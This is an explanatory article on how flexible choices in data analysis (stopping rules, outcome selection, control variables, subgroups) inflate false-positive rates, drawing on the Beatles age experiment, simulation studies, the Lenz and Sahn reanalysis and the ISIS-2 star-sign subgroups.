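# How choices in data analysis can produce favourable results

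## How can a choice of analysis produce a result?

Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible ways to analyse one set of data. After collecting measurements, a researcher still has to decide which people to keep in the analysis, which variables to hold constant, how to express the measurements and which statistical test to run. Most of these decisions have more than one defensible answer, and different answers can lead to different results. If the researcher decides after seeing the results, the data can appear to support a false claim. Psychologists often call this flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom", a term used in *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), an article that did much to make the problem widely known.

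The article reports an experiment on whether listening to a song can change a person's age. Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or "Kalimba", an instrumental piece that came with Windows 7. They then gave their date of birth and their father's age, and the researchers used the father's age to adjust for differences in baseline age. After that adjustment, the students who had heard the Beatles song were on average nearly a year and a half younger than the others (20.1 versus 21.5 years), a difference that is statistically significant by the usual convention (p = .040).

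No song can do that, which is why the researchers chose the question. Looking back on the article, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that they had wanted a hypothesis no psychologist would believe. Because the hypothesis is known to be false, the significant result can only be due to chance. Yet the participants were real, the statistical test was standard, and every number in the report was correct.

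Later in the article, the researchers described the experiment in full. Thirty-four students took part, including a third group, left out of the original report, who listened to "Hot Potato", a children's song by The Wiggles. The researchers analysed the data after every session of about ten participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. They collected twelve measures and reported two; the other ten included mother's age, gender, political orientation, the square root of 100 and how much the student would enjoy eating at a diner. The students also said how old they felt. A companion experiment with 30 students reported that measure, and people felt significantly older after "Hot Potato" (p = .033). In the Beatles experiment, students felt somewhat older after "When I'm Sixty-Four", the opposite direction to the reported age difference, but this was not significant (p = .168). Without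 father's age in the analysis, the average ages were 20.3 and 21.2, and the p-value was .33.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that the groups differ in age only because of chance in who was assigned to each group. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true and the researcher fixed the analysis in advance. So p = .040 means that chance alone would produce an age gap at least this large, relative to the spread of ages, in 4 out of 100 such experiments. Researchers call a result significant if its p-value does not exceed a significance threshold, written α (alpha) and by convention .05. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. The false-positive rate, also called the Type I error rate, is how often a procedure produces a significant result when there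 is no effect. It equals α for a single test that the researcher fixed in advance. The figure of .040 is not correct here because nobody had decided beforehand to compare these two songs, on this outcome, in 20 students, with father's age held constant.

Father's age served here as a control variable, or covariate, which is a variable that an analyst adds to hold it constant while estimating the effect of another. A subgroup is a part of the sample that the analyst examines separately, such as women or patients with mild disease. A transformation is a change in how the analyst expresses a measurement, such as taking its logarithm or splitting ages into "young" and "old". A specification is one complete set of choices about variables, sample, transformations and statistical model. Even a few choices can produce many specifications. The Beatles data included two obvious outcomes (age by birth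 date and felt age) and three pairs of songs. If an analyst considered only father's age, mother's age, gender and political orientation as control variables, and used at most one, there would be five options, including no control, and 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 specifications, not counting the repeated looks at the data.

### The arithmetic of several tests

Suppose that there is no effect and that a researcher runs k tests, each at threshold α, whose outcomes are independent of one another. A single test stays non-significant with probability 1 − α, and all k of them do so with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

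1 − (1 − α)^k

With α = .05, this is just under 10% for two tests, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. With fourteen or more tests, a false positive is more likely than not. Trying several analyses and reporting one because it reached significance is called p-hacking, a label Simmons and colleagues introduced a few years after their article. A reader of a p-hacked report sees one p-value below .05 and cannot tell which of these percentages applies.

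A reader who knew k, the number of tests, could apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by k. A researcher who ran twenty tests would then need p ≤ .0025 in at least one of them. But the number of choices made in an analysis is seldom known. Simmons and colleagues considered such a correction and rejected it, partly because nobody can say which choices, and how many, contributed to a given finding. They added that without an explicit rule for every kind of choice, researchers would also have to choose how to apply the correction.

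The formula assumes independent tests, but real specifications are rarely independent, since they reuse the same people and often nearly the same variables. A second test adds a full extra chance of error if its outcome is uncorrelated with the first, and none if the two correlate perfectly. In between, it adds part of one, because groups that happen to come out alike on one measure will tend to come out alike on the other. Three independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 14.3%. Simmons and colleagues simulated three overlapping tests, one on each of two outcomes with a correlation of .50 and one on their average, and found a rate of 9.5%, which is still nearly double the nominal 5%.

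A large sample does not protect against such accidents, because the threshold for significance depends on sample size. With n people in each of two groups, and a measurement whose standard deviation is σ, chance typically produces differences between the group averages of about σ√(2/n), and a difference counts as significant if it exceeds roughly twice that amount. Making the sample a hundred times larger shrinks both the chance differences and the threshold to a tenth of their former size. Each test therefore still has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive in k tests is still the one that the formula gives.

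Adding participants can make a false positive more likely if the researcher tests as the data come in. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations in each of two groups, tests after every further observation per group, and stops either at the first significant result or at 50 per group. In 22% of simulations, the researcher found an effect that did not exist. A researcher who kept adding participants without limit would be certain to find one eventually.

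Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. To be significant, a difference must exceed a certain threshold, whatever the true effect is. In a simple comparison with 50 people per group, that threshold is about 0.4 standard deviations. A researcher who reports only significant differences from samples of this size will report effects of 0.4 or more even if the true effect is zero. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it at least about twofold. A larger sample does reduce this problem. With 300 people per group the threshold falls to 0.16, so false findings tend to be small. The Beatles data show the same link between significance and size, since controlling for father's age lowered the p-value from .33 to .040 and widened the age gap from 0.9 to 1.4 years.

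### What simulations add

When choices overlap and combine, exact formulas become unwieldy, so Simmons and colleagues used simulation. They drew random observations from the same normal distribution, 20 for each experimental group, so no true difference existed between the groups. For each kind of flexibility, they ran every analysis it permitted and calculated the share of 15,000 simulated samples in which at least one analysis gave a significant result.

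| Flexibility that the researcher uses | False positives at p < .05 | False positives at p < .01 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Two outcomes (correlation .50): test either one, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| B. Test at 20 observations per group; if not significant, add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C. Test without gender, with gender as a control variable, or with an effect that may differ by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
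| D. Run three conditions; report any pair of them, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| A and B together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Each choice alone raises the false-positive rate to between about one and a half and two and a half times its nominal value. (The figure for gender includes cases in which the effect differed significantly between men and women, as well as the effect of adding a control variable.) In the simulation, combining all four kinds of flexibility raises the rate to 60.7%. If they worked separately, the chance that at least one would produce a false positive would be about 36%. The simulated rate is higher because every option can be combined with every other, so three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of treating gender and four comparisons between conditions make 72 possible analyses.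 These analyses overlap heavily, and the formula above gives the same rate for about 18 independent tests.

A stricter threshold only partly solves the problem. At .01, the full combination still yields a false positive in 21.5% of samples. That is about a third of the rate at .05, but it is more than twenty times the nominal 1%, while the rate at .05 is about twelve times the nominal 5%. All these figures assume a researcher who would use every option in the list if necessary, and they do not measure how many researchers do so. Simmons and colleagues thought their estimates might be conservative, because they had left out other common freedoms, such as choosing among several control variables or excluding some participants.

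A later study covers more of these freedoms. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, compiled twelve p-hacking strategies from the methodological literature:

- choosing among outcomes
- choosing among predictors or experimental conditions
- testing repeatedly as data accumulate
- excluding outliers
- adding control variables
- dropping items from a questionnaire scale
- transforming variables
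- cutting a continuous variable into categories
- switching between statistical tests
- choosing how to fill in missing values
- analysing subgroups
- rounding a p-value down to the threshold

The effect of rounding on the false-positive rate can be calculated directly, since someone who rounds .051 down to .05 has a rate of 5.1%. For the other eleven strategies, Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated data with no true effect, so every significant result at α = .05 was a false positive. They ran each condition 30,000 times, with samples of 30, 50, 100 and 300. These are the sizes of each group for t-tests, which compare two averages, and of the whole sample for regressions, which relate an outcome to one or more predictors. Within each strategy they varied how far the researcher would go, for instance with 3, 5 or 10 candidate outcomes, and, where it mattered, how strongly the variables correlated.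 They simulated only what a person might plausibly try by hand, without a script that loops through every combination, so actual false-positive rates could exceed the upper ends of their ranges.

With ten uncorrelated outcomes, the simulated false-positive rate reached roughly 40%, as the formula predicts. Switching between an ordinary t-test and its usual substitutes raised it only to about 7.5%, because these tests use the same data and mostly agree. Across all strategies, the rate rose more when there were more tests and when the data used in them were less alike. Sample size rarely made much difference. Stefan and Schönbrodt also simulated researchers who move on to another strategy when one has failed. Each additional strategy then raised the rate less than it would have alone. Excluding outliers added ten percentage points by itself, but only 3.5 at the end of such a sequence. This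 fits with the steep rise in the older simulations, where the researcher could combine every option with every other.

Stefan and Schönbrodt compared researchers who report the first significant p-value they find with researchers who run a set of tests and report the smallest. The choice between these strategies affects the pattern of published p-values but not the false-positive rate, which depends on how many tests the researcher would have been willing to run. Someone who gets a significant result on the second test, but would have continued to a tenth, has the false-positive rate of ten tests. Some statisticians extend this reasoning to researchers who ran only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had been different, which is known as forking paths.

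Researchers disagree about whether p-hacking inflates error rates. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, accepts that it does if one assesses everything the researcher did, reported or not, but defends another view, on which an error rate applies to the inference that the researcher reports. If a researcher tests twenty different null hypotheses, for example, only the thirteenth test might give a significant result. On this view, the 64% error rate applies to the claim that at least one of the twenty null hypotheses is false, which the researcher did not make. The reported claim concerns only the thirteenth hypothesis, which had one test and one opportunity for error, so its error rate is 5%.

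Rubin's position is consistent, and it has some force when the hypotheses really are separate. It is less helpful when thirty specifications all bear on one question, such as whether a song changes people's age, and the researcher would have answered yes based on any one of them. On Rubin's principles, the reported test still concerns a single statistical hypothesis, and Type I error rates do not measure the errors that can occur in going from that hypothesis to a claim about songs and ages. Rubin also grants that hiding the null results may bias that step in some circumstances. Readers who want to know how often such reports mislead therefore still need the higher figure, whatever it is called.

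### Selection without deceit

P-hacking differs from fabrication, in which a researcher invents or falsifies data. Around 2010, the three researchers who ran the Beatles experiment had stopped believing many of the findings they read, but they did not suspect fraud. According to their 2018 account, their best guess was that researchers ran many analyses on the same data and reported the significant ones. Many colleagues they knew readily admitted to dropping outcomes, conditions or participants to get significant results, and so did the three themselves. Everyone considered this a minor offence, like jaywalking, but the simulations convinced the three that it was a serious one, more like bank robbery.

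Publication bias is selection among whole studies. Journals prefer significant results, and researchers leave the other studies unpublished. Stefan and Schönbrodt use the term p-hacking only for selection within one data set. The two distort the literature in similar ways but need different remedies. A public archive of all completed studies would expose the missing ones, but readers still couldn't interpret any study in it without knowing how the researchers had arrived at their analysis, as Simmons and colleagues pointed out.

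A third practice is to invent a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as a prediction, which methodologists call HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". In p-hacking, by contrast, the researcher keeps the hypothesis and changes the analysis to support it. The distinction is not always clear. Suppose that a treatment shows no effect overall but a significant one in women. The calculations could be identical whether a researcher p-hacks, by presenting this as evidence that the treatment works, or HARKs, by claiming to have predicted an effect in women.

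Researchers can get a favourable result through their choice of analysis without intending to deceive anyone. Simmons and colleagues checked how researchers treated implausibly fast or slow reaction times in about 30 articles in *Psychological Science*. Some discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, others used a cutoff of 150, 200 or 300, and others removed the fastest 2.5%. Cutoffs for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong. A researcher might discard everything under 200 milliseconds and get p = .08, then try 300 and get p = .04. There are decent arguments for 300, and the researcher will find them, because people are good at reaching justifiable conclusions that also suit their wishes, as psychologists have documented at length. If the two p-values had been reversed, the same researcher would have found the arguments for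 200.

Honesty is therefore a poor safeguard. A researcher can make a series of such decisions, each for a real reason, and reach a false result while sincerely believing that the data led there. For this reason, Simmons and colleagues proposed rules for disclosing the choices to readers. They doubted that switching to Bayesian statistics would help, since it would introduce further choices.

### Earlier descriptions of the problem

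The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described the problem in 1843, long before it had a name, using births as his example. A statistician can divide births by season, by the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion, and by many other features. The more divisions the statistician tries, the more likely it is that chance alone will make the share of boys differ markedly in one of them. Cournot observed that unsuccessful attempts usually leave no trace, so an outsider who sees only the striking division cannot judge how surprising it is. In 1956 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot described the consequence for significance tests. Researchers who explore their material proceed by "trying and selecting" and so capitalize on coincidences (English translation quoted in Zwaan, 2014, *Back to the Future*). De Groot's *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research*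 (English translation 2014) accepts tests in such exploratory work, provided researchers realize that the tests "do not have evidential impact". De Groot already wanted researchers to register their hypotheses and the details of the testing procedure in advance, but only two publications had cited the original by the time it was translated. In economics, Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, described colleagues fitting "many, perhaps thousands" of statistical models and reporting the one or several they found pleasing. Leamer considered this search often well intentioned but had no doubt that it invalidates the traditional theory of inference.

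## How can the choice of control variables produce a result?

Analysts usually add control variables by regression, a method that fits an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. The weight on the treatment, or whatever variable the study is about, estimates that variable's effect with the controls held constant. Dividing this estimate by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance between samples, gives the t-statistic. At the .05 threshold, a result is significant if t is above about 2 or below about −2. Adding a control variable can therefore make a result significant by moving the estimate further from zero or by shrinking the standard error.

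### Chance imbalance in randomised experiments

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average over many experiments, but in any single experiment they differ a little on every characteristic. Regression corrects the comparison for such a difference as follows:

adjusted difference = raw difference − slope × imbalance

The imbalance is the treatment group's average on the control variable minus the comparison group's average. The slope is how much the outcome rises within the groups for each extra unit of the control variable.

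Suppose a school randomly assigns 50 of 100 pupils to a new mathematics course. On the final test, where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the course group does 3 points better. The standard error is 10 × √(2/50) = 2, so t is 1.5 and the result is not significant. The pupils had sat another test before the course, also with a standard deviation of 10, and the course group happened to score 2 points lower on it. Each extra point on the early test is associated with 0.6 more points on the final one, so controlling for the early test raises the difference to 3 − 0.6 × (−2) = 4.2 points. The early test also explains 36% of the variation in final scores, which lowers the remaining standard deviation from 10 to 8 and the standard error from 2 to 1.6. Now t is 4.2/1.6 = 2.6, which is significant. If the difference had stayed at 3 points, the smaller standard error would have raised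 t only to 1.9.

If the course group had instead scored 2 points higher on the early test, the adjusted difference would have been 1.8 points and t would have been 1.1. Random assignment makes both imbalances equally likely, so a researcher who decides in advance to control for the early test favours neither outcome. But the school probably also knows the pupils' ages, attendance and marks in other subjects. Chance will have left the course group at a disadvantage on about half of these, and controlling for that half raises the estimate. A researcher who keeps only those controls will overstate the course's effect. Controlling for father's age widened the gap between the groups in the Beatles experiment in the same way.

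How much the outcome changes with a control variable (the slope) matters as much as how much the control differs between the groups (the imbalance). In one of Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, a researcher tested a treatment without controls, then with each of three to ten controls separately, and finally with the controls added one after another. The false-positive rate rose mainly when the controls correlated with the outcome. Otherwise, the slope was close to zero and even many controls made little difference.

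Choosing controls by p-value also distorts estimates of real effects. In *Trusting covariate adjustment*, Coppock (2023) simulated experiments with 500 participants and a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The simulated researcher ran four regressions with different combinations of two useful control variables and reported the one with the lowest p-value. On average this overstated the effect by 0.027 standard deviations, or about a quarter. The researcher's 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true effect in 95% of experiments, contained it in about 92%. The selected estimates were still typically closer to the truth than the raw differences between groups, because both controls removed considerable noise. Always using both controls gave estimates with negligible bias that varied about 30% less than the raw differences.

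### Confounding and suppression

In observational data, people are not randomly assigned to a treatment, so those who receive it may differ systematically from those who do not. The formula above still holds, but the imbalance no longer tends towards zero as the sample grows. A confounder is a variable that influences both the outcome and who receives the treatment. If an analyst leaves one out, the estimate is wrong by the slope times the imbalance. Econometricians call this error omitted-variable bias.

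Controlling for pupils' earlier scores can shrink or enlarge the estimated benefit of private tutoring. Suppose that tutored pupils score 5 points higher than others in an exam, but also scored 5 points higher the year before, and that each extra point the year before predicts 0.8 extra points in the exam. The adjusted difference is 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 point, so most of the apparent benefit arose because the tutored pupils were already stronger. Now suppose that a school tutors struggling pupils, who scored 5 points lower than others the year before and now score 1 point higher. The adjusted difference is 1 − 0.8 × (−5) = 5 points. When a control variable enlarges an estimate like this, the effect is known as suppression. The adjustment is legitimate in this example, because the raw comparison hid most of a real benefit.

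Adding a control variable can even reverse the sign of an estimate. In Religion in Public's *Attending Church Encourages Acceptance of Atheists* (2025), church attendance by itself was associated with less support for atheists, but with more support once the regression included a scale of Christian nationalism. The post rejects the conclusion that attending church makes people more accepting. Whether the scale belongs in the regression depends on cause and effect. If Christian nationalism leads people to attend church, it is a confounder. If churchgoing fosters Christian nationalism, holding the scale constant removes part of the effect of churchgoing. Both accounts fit the same correlations, so an analyst cannot choose between them from the regression alone.

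### Controls that create bias

Adding a control variable can make an estimate worse, for example when the treatment affects that variable. Suppose a training programme raises people's pay solely by moving them into better-paid occupations. An analyst who controls for occupation compares trained and untrained people in the same jobs, so the programme will appear to have no effect on pay. This choice helps anyone who would prefer to find no effect, such as a company testing whether its product causes harm.

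Controlling for a common effect of the treatment and the outcome can create an association between them where none existed. Imagine 400 people, half of whom take a drug that always causes nausea but does not affect a certain illness. Half of each group falls ill. Everyone with nausea or the illness, and no one else, visits a clinic, so the visitors are all 200 people who took the drug, 100 of them ill, and the 100 people who did not take it but fell ill. Among visitors, the illness rate is 50% with the drug and 100% without it. An analyst who controls for clinic visits will wrongly conclude that the drug protects against the illness.

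A variable measured before the treatment cannot be an effect of the treatment, but controlling for that variable may still increase bias. Suppose that a measured confounder makes a treatment look 3 points better than it is, while an unmeasured one makes it look 3 points worse. The raw comparison is then correct, and controlling for the measured confounder introduces an error of 3 points.

The methodological literature gives conflicting advice on which controls to use. *Bias amplification and bias unmasking* (Middleton, Scott, Diakow and colleagues, 2016) cites some recommendations to include variables related to who receives the treatment, and others to choose variables by their relationship to the outcome. It also cites a complaint that political scientists are encouraged to include as many controls as possible, regardless of the risk of added bias. A researcher could therefore find support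 in the literature for several different sets of controls, and for the different results they produce.

### How far controls can move a result

The two routes to significance are not equally easy. Tsao, Perry and Cinelli (2024), in *On the minimum strength of (unobserved) covariates to overturn an insignificant result*, separated them by writing the change in t as a product. For a test of whether an effect is zero, and ignoring signs,

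new t / old t = (new estimate / old estimate) × (old standard error / new standard error)

To double t, a control must double the estimate, halve the standard error or do some of each. Its power to do so depends on two quantities. One, written here as R²(Y), is the share of the outcome's remaining variation that the control explains, after the treatment and any existing controls have explained what they can. The other, R²(D), is the share of the treatment's own remaining variation that the control explains. It is large when people who received the treatment differ greatly from the others on the control variable. Except in very small samples,

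new standard error / old standard error ≈ √[(1 − R²(Y)) / (1 − R²(D))]

If the control is unrelated to the treatment, R²(D) is zero and adding the control doesn't change the estimate. Raising t from 1 to 2 then requires halving the standard error, so √(1 − R²(Y)) must equal 1/2. Whatever the sample size, this means the control must explain 75% of the outcome's remaining variation, which few variables do.

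Tsao and colleagues also worked out what a control must explain when random assignment has left an imbalance so large that chance exceeds it only one time in twenty. The table gives both requirements for reaching significance at .05. (The first column gives 74% for t = 1 because the exact threshold is slightly below 2.)

| t without the control | Share of remaining variation the control must explain if the estimate does not move | Share needed with a large chance imbalance in the favourable direction |
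|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 93% | 32% |
| 1.00 | 74% | 16% |
| 1.25 | 59% | 10% |
| 1.50 | 41% | 5% |
| 1.75 | 20% | 1% |

Tsao and colleagues conclude that adding controls should seldom make a low t-statistic significant in a randomised trial. That is reasonable for a control chosen in advance, but a researcher who can choose among ten unrelated controls has a chance of about 22% that at least one will have an imbalance this large in the favourable direction. The second column of percentages is more relevant in that case, and a result that starts at t = 1.5 needs only a small increase to become significant.

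Observational data allow much more movement. The estimate changes by

old standard error × √df × √[R²(Y) × R²(D) / (1 − R²(D))]

where df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations minus the number of weights that the regression estimates. With 100 degrees of freedom and no limit on how closely the control and the treatment are related, a control that explains only 2.9% of the outcome's remaining variation can lift t from 1 to 2. It does so despite making the estimate less precise. The standard error nearly doubles, but the estimate becomes almost four times as large. With 1,000 degrees of freedom, the control needs to explain only 0.29%. If t is the same in both samples, the estimate in the larger one is smaller to begin with, so a slight bias is enough to multiply it. A large sample thus makes suppression easier, while it does nothing to make the precision route easier.

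The same algebra gives an upper limit on what an analyst can achieve by choosing among a given set of controls. If R²(Y) and R²(D) describe all the available controls together, then in the usual case no selection from them can produce a t-statistic above

√(df − 1) × [(t/√df) × √(1 − R²(D)) + √(R²(Y) × R²(D))] / √(1 − R²(Y))

where t is the value without controls. Tsao and colleagues give an example with 40 controls, which an analyst can combine in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ways. With 100 degrees of freedom, t = 1 and both R² values at 0.08, the limit is 1.83. None of the trillion specifications would be significant, and nobody needs to run them to find out.

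The limit is higher with realistic values. In a sample of this size, 40 variables of pure noise would by chance explain about 40% of the variation in both the outcome and the treatment. Replacing 0.08 with 0.40 in the formula raises the limit to about 6.1, well beyond any ordinary threshold. An analyst with this many controls can therefore rarely use this method to rule out a favourable specification.

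Amlani and Collitt studied whether moving from postal voting on request to sending every voter a ballot affected the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote in US counties. None of their three specifications gave a significant effect, and t was 0.12 in the one that Tsao and colleagues examined. Twelve optional controls allow 4,096 specifications, and the upper limit on t across them was 20.7, so a significant result was possible. Tsao and colleagues ran all 4,096 and found that 510, about one in eight, were significant. Greater precision alone could not have made the effect significant, since a control unrelated to the policy would have had to explain 99.6% of the remaining variation in the vote.

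### Undisclosed suppression in political science

*Achieving Statistical Significance with Control Variables and Without Transparency* (Lenz and Sahn, 2020) examined how often published findings depend on suppression. Lenz and Sahn used three volumes of the *American Journal of Political Science*, which required researchers to post their data and code. They included articles that used a standard statistical model with at least one control and rested mainly on a single finding other than a null result. This left 64 articles, 49 observational and 15 experimental. From each, they took one model that represented the main finding, choosing the version with the full set of controls, and reran it without the controls, keeping only variables that the research design required.

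In more than 30% of the observational articles that Lenz and Sahn reanalysed, the key finding was statistically significant only because adding control variables increased the estimated effect, which is known as suppression. None of these articles disclosed or justified this. Lenz and Sahn accept that such increases can be legitimate, but they point out that readers, reviewers and editors were not told that the findings depended on them.

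In Lenz and Sahn's supplementary analyses, 15 of the 49 observational articles reported a result without controls, and in these the controls hardly lowered the p-value on average. In the other 34, the p-value fell more on average, and in 68% of them the controls increased the main estimate. Controls in general showed no such tendency. Taken individually, 51% increased the main estimate and the rest reduced it. Lenz and Sahn also found that most of the fall in p-values came from larger estimates rather than smaller standard errors, as expected from the algebra.

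P-hacking would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the researchers tried several sets of controls. Across all 64 articles, 16 main results became significant only with controls, while the reported percentages imply that about two lost significance when controls were added. Part of that imbalance comes from how the sample was formed. A study whose effect disappeared with controls would usually have ended with a null result, making it harder to publish and ineligible for the reanalysis. Whatever the researchers' reasons for choosing their controls, the missing disclosure meant that readers of these articles could not see that the conclusion depended on them.

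Dan Sacks of Indiana University objected to an early version of the study, and Bellemare (2017) published the objection in full in *Follow-Up on Achieving Statistical Significance via Covariates*. Sacks argued that bias concerns the expected value of an estimate, which is its average over many samples. If a control leaves the expected value unchanged and only makes the estimate more precise, a result that is significant only with the control may simply mean that the study was too small to reach significance without it. Sacks imagined a randomised trial of cash transfers that estimates an effect on happiness of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.06. Controlling for characteristics measured before the payments changes the estimate to 0.09 and the standard error to 0.04. The effect is now significant, although the estimate is slightly smaller.

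Sacks is right about such cases, and the adjusted estimate was also better in the mathematics course. But this defence covers few of the articles that Lenz and Sahn identified, because the estimates themselves had grown. It also needs strong controls, since the earlier characteristics would have to explain about 56% of the variation in happiness to cut the standard error from 0.06 to 0.04. Bellemare accepted the point about precision, but replied that the concern had been researchers searching for significance, which they have more scope to do with observational data than with randomised trials.

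### Screening pure noise

Researchers often choose more than the controls for a fixed treatment. They start with many candidate predictors, keep those that look promising and report a regression on just those. In a 1983 demonstration, the statistician David Freedman generated 100 observations of an outcome and 50 predictors, all independent random numbers, so none of the predictors had any real relationship to the outcome. He ran a regression on all 50, then used the same data to run a second regression on only the predictors with p-values below .25 in the first. The second regression appeared to show a real relationship, a result now known as Freedman's paradox.

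Freedman repeated the simulation ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times, with these average results:

| | All 50 predictors | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 50% | 31% |
| F-statistic for the whole regression | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value for the whole regression | .50 | .011 |

The F-statistic is used to test whether the predictors together explain more than the same number of random variables would. Fifty random predictors explain about half the variation among 100 observations by chance. The first test allows for this, so its average F-statistic is close to 1 and its average p-value is .50. About 12 or 13 predictors pass the screening. A random dozen would explain about 12% of the variation, but these explain 31% because they were selected for happening to fit best. The second test is calculated as if they had been the only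 candidates.

The risk of false positives depends on how many candidate variables there are relative to the amount of data. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, say that unrelated variables commonly appear highly significant when the number of variables is similar in magnitude to the number of data points. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, studied a method in which software adds predictors one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit. They found that the false-positive rate becomes a practical concern once there is more than one variable for every four observations. The simulation behind Freedman's paradox, which was by a different Freedman, had one for every two.

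Screening control variables by how well they predict the outcome makes the p-values of the selected variables misleading. In a randomised experiment, a researcher who screens without looking at the treatment can still test the treatment fairly, because random assignment is unrelated to all the control variables. But in an observational study, a confounder closely related to the treatment may fail the screening because the data cannot separate its influence from the treatment's. Dropping it brings back the omitted-variable bias that it was meant to remove.

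### When a control is justified

A larger estimate or a smaller p-value does not show whether a control was a good choice. A stated causal reason is more useful. For a confounder, the researcher should be able to explain why the variable affects both the outcome and who receives the treatment, and why neither of them affects it. For a control used only to improve precision, it is enough that it predicts the outcome and was fixed before the treatment. In a case of suppression, the researcher should also explain why the raw comparison understates the effect. In the tutoring example, it does so because the school chose pupils who were already behind.

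An explanation of how a control affects the main estimate in a regression with no other controls will often hold in a regression with many. Lenz and Sahn, whose sample averaged nine controls per regression, tested this by adding each control to a regression that had no others and by removing it from the full one. The two effects on the main estimate were strongly related. This weakens the objection researchers might raise that nobody can explain what each control does when there are so many.

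Readers also need to see the result without the control. Bellemare writes that applied economists commonly present several specifications side by side, from one with no controls to one with all of them, and recommends showing the one without controls first. In the tutoring example, a reader would see the benefit grow from 1 point to 5 and could ask whether the pupils' earlier marks justify the change.

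Trusting a finding only if it is significant both with and without controls would be a mistake, because this rule tends to select experiments in which chance has exaggerated the effect. In Coppock's simulation, where the true effect was 0.1, experiments that met the rule gave an average estimate of about 0.22 without controls and 0.21 with the selected controls. In observational data, the rule would also reject the tutoring result, where the raw comparison is the misleading one.

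## How can the choice of subgroup produce a result?

An analyst can keep the same control variables but change who is in the analysis. If a treatment shows no effect in a whole trial, the analyst can test women and men separately, then younger and older patients, then mild and severe cases. Each characteristic divides the same people again and adds at least two more tests. The analyst can also combine characteristics, for example by testing only older women with mild disease. If six characteristics each have two categories, the analyst can include either category or both for each one, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible groups, including the whole sample.

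Researchers can find a plausible explanation for why a drug would work in almost any of these groups. They might say that it works only in severe cases because those patients had the most to gain, or only in mild cases because the disease had not yet done too much damage.

### False benefits and false exceptions

If a researcher tests an ineffective treatment in 12 subgroups that do not overlap, such as regions, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, and the chance of at least one that favours the treatment is 26%. Overlapping subgroups increase these chances less. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated a researcher who tests the whole sample and then both halves of one or more random two-way groupings. A single grouping raised the false-positive rate to slightly above 10%, and the rate rose quickly with three and five groupings.

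Subgroups can also make a real effect seem to disappear. Suppose that a treatment works equally well in everyone and that its effect in the whole trial is three standard errors from zero. In large samples, statisticians usually call this ratio z instead of t, so z = 3. If a researcher splits the trial into ten equal subgroups, the standard error in each is √10 times as large, and the expected z is 3/√10 = 0.95. The treatment then has a 17.1% chance of looking harmful in any given subgroup, and the chance that it looks harmful in at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.829¹⁰ = 85%. On average, it will look harmful in one or two subgroups and show a statistically significant benefit in one or two others.

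*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) provided a famous demonstration. It reported on 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks in 417 hospitals. Aspirin clearly saved lives, as 804 of the 8,587 patients in the aspirin groups died of vascular causes within five weeks, against 1,016 of the 8,600 given a placebo. The report also divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to increase mortality by 9% among those born under Gemini or Libra (standard deviation 13, here the same as a standard error), while it reduced mortality by 28% among everyone else (standard deviation 5).

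EBCTCG, an Oxford group that pools the results of breast cancer trials, uses the death counts from an aspirin trial as a warning about subgroup results. Among Geminis and Libras, 150 patients died with aspirin and 147 with placebo, while among the other signs the counts were 654 and 869. According to SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, Richard Peto, who helped to lead the trial, opposed this sort of data dredging in principle. He and his colleagues agreed to a request for further subgroup results, but published the results by star sign first.

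The aspirin effect was much stronger than the one in the example above, with a z of about 5.2. Even so, if such a trial is divided into twelve equal subgroups, there is a 56% chance that aspirin will look harmful in at least one of them.

### Significant in one group but not in the other

Researchers often conclude that a treatment works in women but not in men because the result is significant in women and not in men. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for reporting randomised trials, call this approach common but misleading. Suppose that a treatment raises a score by 5 points in women and 3 points in men, each with a standard error of 2. Then z is 2.5 in women (p = .012) and 1.5 in men (p = .13). An interaction test compares the two effects with each other instead of comparing each with zero:

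z = (effect in women − effect in men) / √(SE² in women + SE² in men)

Here that is 2/√8 = 0.7, with a p-value of .48. Chance easily explains a gap of 2 points, so the trial gives little reason to treat men and women differently.

This mistake will often produce a difference where none exists. Researchers commonly plan a trial to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. If the effect is the same in everyone, each half of such a trial has only about 50% power. So in about half of these trials, the effect will be significant in one half of the patients but not in the other.

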